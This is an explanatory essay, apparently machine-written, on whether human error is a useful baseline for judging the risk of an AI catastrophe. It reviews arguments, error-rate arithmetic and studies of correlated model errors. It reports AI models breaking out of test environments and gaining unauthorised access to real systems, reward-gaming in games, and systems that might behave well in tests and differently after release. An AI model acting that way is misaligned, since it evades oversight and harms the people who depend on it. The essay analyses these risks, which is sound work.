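# Human error as a baseline for judging the risk of an AI catastrophe

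## What is being compared, and the arguments that rest on it

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use human error as a baseline because its rate has often been measured and societies have long experience of living with the results. They ask whether AI systems will make more or fewer mistakes than people do, and use the answer to judge how dangerous the technology is. The gravest danger at issue is that AI might destroy humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. Those who doubt this often point out that civilisation has so far survived human folly, even where nuclear weapons were involved. Others reply that the human record is a poor guide to machines that differ from people in speed, number, aims and ability.

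The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on the social network X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, though not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making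 such a decision alone.

His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, but they reached fewer people. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) attributes the difference to timing, because a year of incidents and breakthroughs had already made outsiders uneasy. That summer, according to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

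Evan Hubinger answered Coxon the next day. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

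Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", or by around 2030, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave a minimum probability for the period to 2036, which he offered as a personal view without showing a calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

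Some commentators soon replied that people are the real danger. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) expects that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will be intelligent enough to value it. Franzen sees a much higher risk that some humans will train AI for destructive missions and send it against others. Similarly, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), many AI researchers worry more about nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries than about AI agents suddenly deciding to end humanity.

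Both sides cite human failings. Coxon complained of people who race ahead against their own better judgement, and Franzen fears people who will use a working tool to kill.

### The terms

A baseline is a known rate or level used to judge an unknown risk. For example, a hospital checking whether a scan-reading program is safe might start with how often its own radiologists miss tumours.

A reference class is a group of past cases that someone judges similar enough to a new case to use as a baseline for it. Predicting how AI will perform in combat from how it has performed in business puts war and commerce in one reference class. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that they belong together, because war is rare and unpredictable and lacks the rule of law under which AI companies work.

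An error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a magazine investigation into Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify members of Hamas as targets. Up to 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. An AI takeover that left everyone alive but permanently powerless would count, while a plague that killed half of humanity would not if the survivors rebuilt. This breadth matters when comparing estimates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".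 Hubinger's similar figure covers only the death of all humans within ten years.

An AI system can do harm through mistakes or through misalignment. A mistake is harm that a system causes without aiming at it or foreseeing it, as when a program identifies a shadow as a tumour. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, which it may pursue very competently. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan concerned misalignment, whereas comparisons with human error usually start from mistakes.

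### Four arguments from human error

Humanity has made terrible decisions, including some about nuclear weapons, and has survived them all. The survival argument is that AI's decisions will be no worse, so humanity will probably survive them too.

Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026), who work at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with interests in defence, come close to this argument in *No Man Left Behind*. They defend autonomous weapons by analogy with the atomic bomb. The United States built the largest arsenal in history and used two warheads, and the great powers then avoided direct confrontation for eighty years. They conclude that capability prevents catastrophe more reliably than restraint without it. They credit deterrence, whereas the plain survival argument needs only the record, whatever explains it. In a related argument, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) complains in *No,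 Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that people who predict extinction keep "selling humanity short" and never explain, with any sophistication, how a hostile superintelligence would manage to kill everyone.

The substitution argument is about who should decide. People err often at some tasks. If AI errs less at the same tasks, handing it those decisions lowers the risk.

Military writers have been especially keen on this argument. The investor Marc Andreessen thought AI could reduce deaths in war by "minimizing risk, error, and unnecessary bloodshed" (essay summarised in Fortune, 2023). Penny and colleagues discuss the American landing on the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in February 1945, where marines died because commanders wrongly believed that their bombardment had destroyed most of the defences. They write that an AI targeting system "cannot make the same error" because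 it would require confirmation that a position was destroyed before marking it complete.

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the U.S. Army War College, make a more guarded case in *Meat Versus Machines*, an essay in the college's online journal, War Room. American defence policy keeps a human in charge of lethal decisions partly out of faith in human intuition, and they want militaries to test that faith. Much of their evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared the predictions of clinicians and other professionals with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were often very crude, but they consistently did as well as the experts or better. Hill and Gerras reject the premise that people will always judge better than machines in war, though they do not infer that machines already judge better. Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb use a similar label,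 the "substitution theory of AI", for the assumption that automated systems could replace soldiers. According to Georgia Tech, they think that machines predict well but depend on data and judgement, and so complement people.

According to the human-frailty argument, the harm comes from human recklessness, error and malice, and AI has no malice of its own. Scenarios of AI takeover therefore deserve little attention, and the people who build and use the machines deserve a great deal. Rafael Hernandez de Santiago's opinion piece in Arab News, *The real danger isn’t AI, it’s human stupidity*, states the argument in its title. Franzen's reply to Coxon is similar, although it rests partly on a hope about how a very intelligent machine would behave.

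The forecaster-error argument is instead about the mistakes of the people who give the warnings. The argument is that predictions of doom have a poor record and warnings about AI are more of the same, so a sensible listener should discount them.

Philip Ball observes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Coxon and Hubinger had said nothing new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published similar warnings in 2014, and Stephen Hawking made them regularly. Ball mainly disputes the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. Marcus makes a similar point. He accepts that Coxon can testify to what people inside the companies believe, but he sees less reason to credit those people with broad expertise about how the world works or how wars go.

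All four arguments tend to make people less worried about an AI takeover, which is probably why they so often appear together. But only the survival argument leads to the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low. The substitution argument supports a comparison. If delegation to AI halved a yearly risk of 2%, a risk of 1% a year would remain. The human-frailty argument is about where attention should go, and a person can accept it and still think the total danger is very large. (Franzen himself sees great value in political solutions and industry cooperation on AI security.) If the forecaster-error argument succeeds, the warnings are unreliable as evidence, and a listener falls back on whatever estimate the remaining evidence supports, which might be low or high.

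"Human error" also means different things in different arguments. In the survival argument it means the worst decisions of governments and armies. In the substitution argument it means wrong answers to a recurring task, such as reading a scan or confirming that a target is destroyed. The human-frailty argument includes malice, which is hardly error in the ordinary sense, and the forecaster-error argument is about false predictions. Evidence about one of these may have no bearing on the others. For example, a trial in which a program beat doctors at diagnosis would support the substitution argument but would not change the record of doom predictions.

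### The argument that runs the other way

Human error can also be a reason to worry more about AI. People build AI systems, decide when to release them and supervise them afterwards. Some of their errors will end up in the systems, and they will miss some of the errors the systems make. Coxon's complaint is an argument of this kind. The people he described knew of the hazard and went ahead because they expected their rivals to do the same.

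An incident reported by CNN on 18 September 2026 and retold by Keating illustrates the half of the argument about human supervision. During the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence report behind this belief was "entirely false" because an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources thought the episode had almost started a war. Keating considers it a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated system's output and overlook signs of trouble that the system has not flagged. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told him that bad intelligence officers have always existed,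 but that AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see where the data came from.

Slovic and Lin (2026) extend the worry to nuclear crises in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argue that current systems could set off a war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information.

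In a later War Room essay, Hill and Gerras expect that human supervisors in a fast war will bundle decisions together, defer too much to the AI's recommendations and change settings without permission, until human control is at best an illusion. They think this weakness counts against insisting on a human supervisor, while Keating sees it as a reason to worry about how militaries are adopting AI.

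### What a good baseline needs

Whether human error can serve as a baseline for AI in a given case depends on how similar the decisions, their consequences and the chances of correction are for humans and AI.

People have no single error rate to use as a baseline, so similar decisions are harder to find than one might expect. Hill and Gerras compare Meehl's clinicians with the firefighters whom the psychologist Gary Klein studied. An experienced firefighter looks at a fire, recalls a similar one, checks whether what worked then would work now, and usually acts well within moments. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, explained why such experts succeed where others fail. Good intuition needs a setting regular enough to learn from, repeated practice in it, and prompt, clear feedback. Measuring an error rate requires roughly the same conditions, since someone has to see many comparable decisions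 and find out how each one ended. As Hill and Gerras point out, war seldom meets these conditions, and training differs from war. A commander's record in exercises is therefore a doubtful baseline for judging either a machine or the commander in battle.

The consequences must also be comparable. Suppose an analyst is wrong about one cargo in ten, both when predicting whether a shipment of furniture will arrive late and when judging whether a ship carries parts for a nuclear weapon. Nobody would accept the furniture record as grounds for trusting the analyst, or an equally accurate program, to check for weapons parts.

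Chances of correction are the easiest of the three to overlook, because they depend on the surroundings rather than on whoever decides. Someone caught the false report about the Chinese ship in time to prevent a boarding. Nuclear command relies on such protection by design. ABC News cites a 2025 report in which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if militaries made AI part of the chain of decisions, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access to it. A record of the errors people made behind those safeguards is therefore a suitable baseline only for AI that cannot get around them.

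## The argument that people, not machines, are the danger

Comparisons with human error usually use it as a benchmark for AI performance. In the human-frailty argument, human error is the source of the danger, so the argument needs no error rate. Readers can test it by checking whether its claim about causes is true and whether its conclusion follows.

*Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence* (Love, 2016) gave an early and clear version of this argument. Love, a cognitive scientist, started from the fact that most AI systems work by maximising some objective. The objective is easy to state in chess or Go because winning has a formal definition. It can be much harder to state outside games, where he expected AI to go wrong "for reasons of incompetence rather than malice".

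Love imagined an AI in charge of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, assigned to thwart a Soviet surprise attack. A nuclear reactor melts down by accident and the power grid briefly collapses. The AI's sensors detect the disruption and the fallout, and it infers that an attack has begun. The president orders it to stand down, but his voice shakes, which the AI takes as evidence that someone is coercing him. It launches the missiles and humanity ends. Love compared this to an autopilot fault that crashes an airliner, and he blamed human incompetence. He thought that if people designed AI to kill, they would just be killing one another with a new tool. He concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would be a threat only through human malice or carelessness.

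Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, defended much the same view ten years later, after AI agents had hacked into outside systems. Whether people or the agents deserve the blame for those incidents is in dispute. "Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own," he wrote. He cited Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at RAND, who considers predictions of extinction closer to prophecies than forecasts because they all rest on crucial assumptions that nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (the deliberate manipulation of the climate). All three would require human action, and even then an actor would have to overcome significant constraints. But the researchers did not rule extinction out.

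### The argument in five steps

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed this argument as a set of premises. They took it from interviews and opinion pieces, and do not attribute all of it to any one person. Most of the team are academic philosophers. Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, so the team are not outsiders to the dispute.

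They use "frailties" to mean the limitations that people typically have. These can be physical, such as limited speed, perception and stamina; mental, such as ignorance, bias and forgetfulness; or moral, such as selfishness, recklessness and weakness of will. Organisations and communities have collective frailties too. Any of these can affect AI at several points. Designers may fail to foresee what a system will do, neglect the quality of its training data or fail to align its values with human ones. Users may trust the system too much or misuse it, by accident or on purpose. Regulators may lack foresight or favour some interests over others.

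In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the existential risk from AI by reducing those frailties.
4. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway, whatever they think about extinction.
5. If people can reduce the risk in this way and have other reasons to do so, they have little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

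The argument's conclusion is that there is little need to study AI takeover. It follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise. Hardly anyone would dispute that people have independent reasons to reduce carelessness and malice, since both already do harm. The premises open to dispute are that human frailty is necessary for a catastrophe, that people can reduce it enough, and that reducing it makes the study of takeover largely unnecessary.

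### Whether a catastrophe needs a human failing

Swoboda and colleagues offer two possible counterexamples to the claim that frailty is necessary. Several research teams might work separately and sensibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination. Or AI systems might make some of the advances themselves, alone or with people, so not every bad decision would come directly from a human failing.

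A defender can answer that these cases do involve human frailty. Combining results without checking the risks is careless, as is handing research over to machines, and a lack of collaboration among researchers is a collective failing. Swoboda and colleagues grant that these points have merit but object that they make the argument's first step trivially true. If a defender can find a human lapse behind every counterexample by tracing the decisions back far enough, the same method will find one behind every harm that any technology has ever done. The first step then applies to a collapsed bridge as much as to a hostile superintelligence, and it gives no reason to think a bridge collapse is more likely than an AI takeover.

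Hiltzik's remark that AI does nothing entirely on its own would be true even if machines escaped all control and killed everyone, because people would still have built the computers, written the training code and switched on the power. The remark therefore cannot be evidence that we live in a safer world than that one.

A little probability makes the problem plainer. Let F stand for human frailty and C for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. If C cannot happen without F, then

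P(C) = P(F) × P(C given F).

If catastrophe requires human frailty, the chance of catastrophe is the chance that frailty is present, P(F), multiplied by the chance of catastrophe when it is, P(C given F). If frailty includes every limit on human knowledge, P(F) is 1, because no developer knows everything. The chance of catastrophe is then P(C given F). Two people could agree that frailty is necessary, yet one could put that chance at one in a million and the other at one in two.

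A defender can respond by defining frailty more narrowly, for instance as a fault that a competent and well-meaning person in the same position would have avoided. The first step is then a real claim, but it may well be false. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, explains how decent work can produce a system with the wrong aims. In reinforcement learning, designers reward a system for good results and let it find its own way to achieve them. One system learned to play a boat-racing game with in-game points as its reward, which seemed a reasonable measure of success. It steered in circles, collecting points repeatedly, instead of trying to win the race.

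Even a well-chosen reward can lead to trouble, because training cannot cover every situation. Researchers trained another system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection, and kept picking them up in places that had no monsters. Both examples come from games and are far from catastrophic, but neither involved malice or gross negligence. Bales and colleagues note that if such behaviour proves hard to foresee before release, well-meaning developers and regulators may lack the tools to avert disaster.

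### Whether people can overcome the failings

Eliminating a necessary condition would eliminate the risk. But nobody expects to eliminate carelessness, so the second step depends on whether reducing it would be enough.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that people, given their physical and mental limits, may be unable to monitor AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. Experts also disagree about whether there is a serious danger. Hinton's assessment differs greatly from that of Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, so at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong. Swoboda and colleagues therefore ask how confident anyone should be that humanity can identify and manage the risks.

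They add that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity will probably have only one chance to respond correctly. That is a problem for a plan that relies on people getting better, because Kahneman's conditions for good intuition included repeated practice and clear feedback, which a disaster that can happen only once doesn't provide.

Hiltzik is more hopeful. Citing some researchers, he holds that people can control AI systems "if they bother to do so". The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees with him about the cause but is less hopeful. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames reckless experiments by companies pursuing superintelligence, and thinks that more responsible behaviour and common-sense safety protocols would spare everyone much dread. But he thinks the companies are so committed to superintelligence that they "seem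 incapable of such reforms", so he wants others to intervene. The second step could still hold if governments supplied the prudence that companies lack, but it would then depend on regulators, who have weaknesses too.

### Whether careful people could ignore takeover

The fifth step has the least support. A good reason to do one thing is seldom a good reason to neglect another. For example, people should stop smoking in bed, but they should also fit smoke alarms. A defender of this step would have to show that studying takeover adds very little or that society lacks the resources to do both.

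In a separate discussion of whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald. It found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while attention to existential risk was rising, judging by Google searches and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. These trends do not show how much more attention AI ethics might have received otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

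A deeper difficulty is that people may have to study takeover to know which human failings matter. To prevent the disaster in Love's nuclear story, for example, an engineer would have to ask what the system would do if it had reason to distrust an order to stand down. Whether a capable machine will accept correction is one of the main questions in research on AI takeover, so the engineer would be studying a takeover scenario to avoid a careless mistake.

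The list of frailties includes a designer's failure to align a system's values with human ones. On that definition, a misaligned superintelligence would be a product of human frailty, and the way to reduce that frailty would be alignment research. Swoboda and colleagues argue more generally that, to keep the argument from being trivial, its defenders must say which failings need fixing and how, and that the answer may call for significant work on doomsday scenarios.

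Franzen's optimism also depends partly on alignment research. He thinks that if a powerful AI did threaten humanity, people could fight back with many tools, including "other comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs". Those AIs will exist only if someone has learned how to align very powerful systems. Franzen favours cooperation on AI security, so he need not accept the fifth step, but a reader who took his optimism as grounds for cutting alignment research would weaken one of the reasons for that optimism.

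Measures against human malice can also affect how much control people keep over AI. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares an AI that has its own virtues with one that is inherently subordinate to people. The results suggest that a very capable virtuous AI would quite reliably refuse to serve vicious ends, whereas a subordinate one would be easier to misuse if the "appropriate" human authorities gave the orders. But the researchers also consider the virtuous AI an existential risk, though of another kind. They have yet to study the trade-off directly. A designer who worried only about bad people would have good reason to build a machine that disobeys bad orders, and might never consider what happens when the machine misjudges which orders are bad.

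### Why human folly can be a reason for more concern

If people are as reckless as the argument implies, they are more likely to design AI carelessly and delegate to it carelessly. In the equation above, raising P(F) raises the chance of catastrophe unless something else lowers P(C given F). The premise that people are the problem is therefore a reason to worry more about AI, including about takeover.

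Bales and colleagues give three reasons why someone might release an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. Some people may not take the danger seriously even as evidence mounts, just as some are unconcerned about climate change. Competition between companies and between governments rewards fast progress, which can lead them to neglect safety. And a system might seem safe during development and become dangerous only after release, so even careful people could misjudge it.

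President Trump stated the competitive motive openly when he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026). He was describing the same kind of race that Coxon had complained of, though his speech does not prove that anyone will skip a safety test.

Human error can do damage at many points. Suppose a company is training a system to manage electricity supplies. A rival is about to release a similar product, so the engineers cut short their search for flaws in the system's objectives. The system performs well for some months, and the grid's operators stop checking its decisions. Then they let it act without approval, because approval slows it down. The regulator relies on the company's own test results and learns of problems late. These are ordinary lapses, and nobody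 involved is malicious. But each lapse removes a chance to catch an earlier one, and the same hurry may cause several of them. If the system has acquired aims that nobody intended, it now has the power to pursue them with little supervision.

Bales and colleagues expect some of this handover to be voluntary. People may give AI systems significant power because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones, and the systems would then not need to seize that power.

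The reversal is also hard to reconcile with a different reassurance, that people will stop before it is too late. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful and malevolent computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, suggested that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues treat this reassurance as a separate argument and do not suggest that the same people hold both. Anyone who did would have to explain why people too careless to be trusted with AI would be careful enough not to build it, or alert enough to switch it off in time.

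Human malice also weakens Franzen's hope that a very intelligent AI would value humanity. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have similarly argued that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection. If intelligence and dangerous goals often go together in people, they presumably could in machines too. This evidence is not decisive, because developers can shape an AI's goals through training far more directly than anyone can shape a person's, but the outcome then depends on the developers' skill and care.

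This does not mean the risk is high in absolute terms. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly impossible, no matter how foolish people are, can accept the reversal and barely change their estimate.

### What a defender can still say

A defender of this argument can drop the claim that AI takeover deserves little study and argue instead that known human failings should take priority. Those failings are already doing harm, and people can act on them without first agreeing about superintelligence.

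A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) supports this position. It covered 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little to back them up, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Few of the papers discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want attention to shift from the worst possible outcomes to how society is already embedding AI, since any future with AI, good or bad, has to develop from those conditions. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the more urgent risks deserve more weight, and he quotes his own 2018 description of fear of AI as "a mirror of our own society".

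This is a much better argument than the five-step one. Some precautions work whatever the cause of the trouble. For example, a strict limit on which computers an AI agent can access would hamper a criminal using the agent, an agent that had misunderstood its task, and an agent with aims of its own. People can impose such a limit without first agreeing on which danger is greatest.

But a weak literature leaves a risk uncertain rather than small. Bareis and colleagues assessed the plausibility of what people write about AI catastrophe, and they searched for papers in September 2024, two years before the agent incidents that prompted the current debate. Present harms are also a poor guide to the danger from a system that behaves well until its release, and people can look for that danger only if they have already thought of it.

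### The cause of a risk and its size

Love's nuclear story supports his claim that people are the cause of the danger, but it also ends in human extinction. Knowing that the designers were at fault would not have saved anyone.

An essay in the magazine Noema similarly argues that AI could accidentally contribute to millions of deaths, for instance if an autonomous nuclear strike system behaved unexpectedly. It describes such an accident as more likely with flawed, "not-so-intelligent" systems than with superintelligence. People who doubt superintelligence therefore still have reason to worry about very large accidents.

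Misuse could be just as destructive. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer and how much easier it would make creating dangerous technologies. He thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would go rogue. Schmidt, who had expected people to turn the computers off, said in 2023 that AI did pose an existential risk, though his concern was malicious use.

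Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration that gives some idea of how people might misuse AI. Researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and used it to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. Making and spreading such a chemical would still take materials and skill, but repurposing the system was easy.

Suppose Franzen is right that misuse is a greater danger than takeover, and suppose it is nine times as likely to end humanity. The total risk could be 10%, with nine percentage points from misuse and one from takeover, or it could be 0.001%, divided in the same proportions. The comparison alone is therefore not enough to determine how worried to be.

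Evidence about the size of the risk has to concern what a person or a machine could actually do. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes one argument for a large risk, which is that some technologies besides AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and AI will speed up their development and give more people access to them. It also gives two replies. Developing a catastrophic technology may not make its use very likely, and technologies deadly enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. These replies, like RAND's finding about the constraints on an attacker, are reasons to think the risk is smaller, and they apply equally to human and machine attackers.

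## How to compare error rates: frequency, severity and shared failure

The substitution argument compares people and AI by how often each is wrong. But the harm from errors also depends on how many decisions there are, how often someone catches a mistake in time, and how much the remaining mistakes cost:

Expected harm = number of decisions × chance of error × chance that nobody catches it × cost.

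"Expected" means the average over many repetitions. A lower error rate reduces one of the four factors and leaves the others open.

Suppose a hospital's doctors write 1,000 prescriptions a week and get 1 in 100 wrong. A pharmacist misses 1 in 10 of these errors, and each missed error costs $500. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $500, or $500 a week. The hospital then brings in an AI system that gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong. The system is quick and cheap, so the hospital uses it for 10,000 prescriptions a week. The pharmacist now has far more to check, seldom finds anything, and misses half of the errors. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $500, or $2,500 a week. The error rate has fallen tenfold and the harm has risen fivefold. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

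A defender of the AI can fairly reply that it does half as much harm per prescription as the doctors did, and that 9,000 more prescriptions a week may be well worth having. This is a good reply when each error costs $500 but a poor one when an error could be catastrophic, because every extra decision adds another chance of irreversible harm.

The chance of catching an error depends partly on whether the check suits that kind of error. According to an article from the United Nations University, many safeguards are designed around typical human failings. Hospitals mark where a surgeon should cut to prevent operations on the wrong side, and casinos rotate their dealers to keep them alert. The article describes the mistakes of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as more scattered. A model might solve complex equations and then output a confident statement that cabbages eat goats.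 Today's best models seldom make such crude mistakes, but a safeguard against fatigue, such as rotating dealers, still wouldn't reduce their errors because they don't get tired.

Some AI errors resemble human ones, though, and a human supervisor may overlook such a mistake because they would have made it themselves. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning problems and found consistent errors in both. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and question format, one model's answers matched individual people's answers as closely as those people's answers matched one another.

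### Rare errors with very large costs

An average error rate doesn't measure the severity tail, the rare errors that do great harm. Suppose people err once in 100 decisions and each error does 1 unit of harm. Their expected harm is 0.01 units per decision. Suppose an AI errs once in 1,000 decisions, and nearly all its errors also do 1 unit of harm, but 1 in 1,000 of them does 1,000,000 units. Its average error then does about 1,001 units of harm, so its expected harm is 0.001 × 1,001, or about 1 unit per decision. That is 100 times the expected harm from people, even though the AI errs a tenth as often.

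A trial would probably miss the very costly error, which happens once in a million decisions. A trial of 10,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of including one. In the other 99% of trials, the AI would seem to make a tenth as many errors as people, at the same cost per error, and most buyers would be very pleased with it.

How long would a trial have to be? If the costly error has probability p on each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting through n decisions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a clean run so long that it would have had only a 5% chance of happening at rate p:

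(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

For a rate of one in a million, that means about 3 million decisions without a very costly error. That record would still not be enough to prefer the AI in the example, because a rate just below one in a million allows an expected loss of nearly 1 unit per decision. Showing with the same confidence that the AI does less harm than people would take about 330 million decisions without such an error.

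At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1991) applied similar reasoning to software for aircraft and nuclear reactors in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure if they ran ten copies at once, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

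Testers can put an AI system through simulated decisions much faster than that, which helps. But the calculation assumes that the chance of failure stays constant and that the test resembles real use. Millions of clean decisions in simulated crises would be weak evidence about real ones if the system could tell them apart. (The same arithmetic limits what the years without a nuclear war can prove about people.)

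One objection to the example is that it gives only the AI a severity tail, when people have one too, as the history of war shows. If 1 in 1,000 human errors also cost 1,000,000 units, the expected loss from people would be about 10 units per decision, ten times the AI's, and the substitution argument would be right. A lower error rate means less harm when the other factors are equal. The two sides therefore need to settle whether AI errors have a heavier tail than human ones, which they cannot learn from average error rates.

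### When safeguards fail together

Institutions seldom let one person do something irreversible alone. Suppose permanently erasing a country's land registry requires three approvals, so that it can happen wrongly only if all three approvers make a mistake. If each approver errs in 1 case out of 100, independently of the others, the probability that all three err on the same case is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

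Suppose three copies of one AI model replace the three people, and each copy errs 1 time in 1,000. Copies that receive the same case may well make the same mistake. If they always err together, three approvals protect no better than one, and the safeguard fails once in 1,000 cases. That makes it a thousand times as likely to fail as it was with the three people, even though each copy is ten times as reliable as a person.

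Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define it as several failures with a shared cause, which can defeat the purpose of having backups. The nuclear industry led the study of such failures, beginning with an American reactor safety study in 1975, but they can occur wherever many machines depend on one component. For example, a software fault can halt a whole fleet of driverless cars.

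Most real approvers are neither fully independent nor identical. A simple formula, which engineers call the beta-factor model, covers the cases in between. Let p be each approver's error rate and β the share of those errors that have a common cause, one that makes all three approvers fail at once. The chance that all three fail is then

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

βp is the chance of an error from a common cause, and the cubed term is the chance that three separate errors coincide. A β of 0 describes people who err independently, and a β of 1 describes copies that always err together.

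| Approvers | Error rate of each (p) | Share with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 1 in 100 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Copies of one model that always err together | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| People who share a few errors | 1 in 100 | 0.01 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| AI systems that share more errors | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 |

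If 1% of the human errors have a common cause, the human safeguard is about 100 times weaker than if the people erred independently. Three AI systems that share 10% of their errors are then as good as the human safeguard.

The cubed term is so small in the last two rows that the comparison depends almost entirely on βp. If an AI has a tenth of the human error rate, a set of AI approvers is safer than a set of human approvers only if β is less than ten times as large for the AI as for people. Checking this requires measuring how often AI systems err together and how often people do.

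### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

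Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking the same test would also converge on them. The 60% figure covers only questions both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often one model errs when another does.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with another complication, which is that two very accurate models will usually agree simply because both are usually right. Their measure of similarity removes this effect:

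Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, which is called chance agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of this trend. Like Kim and colleagues, they relied on multiple-choice tests, and they did not establish why the mistakes converge.

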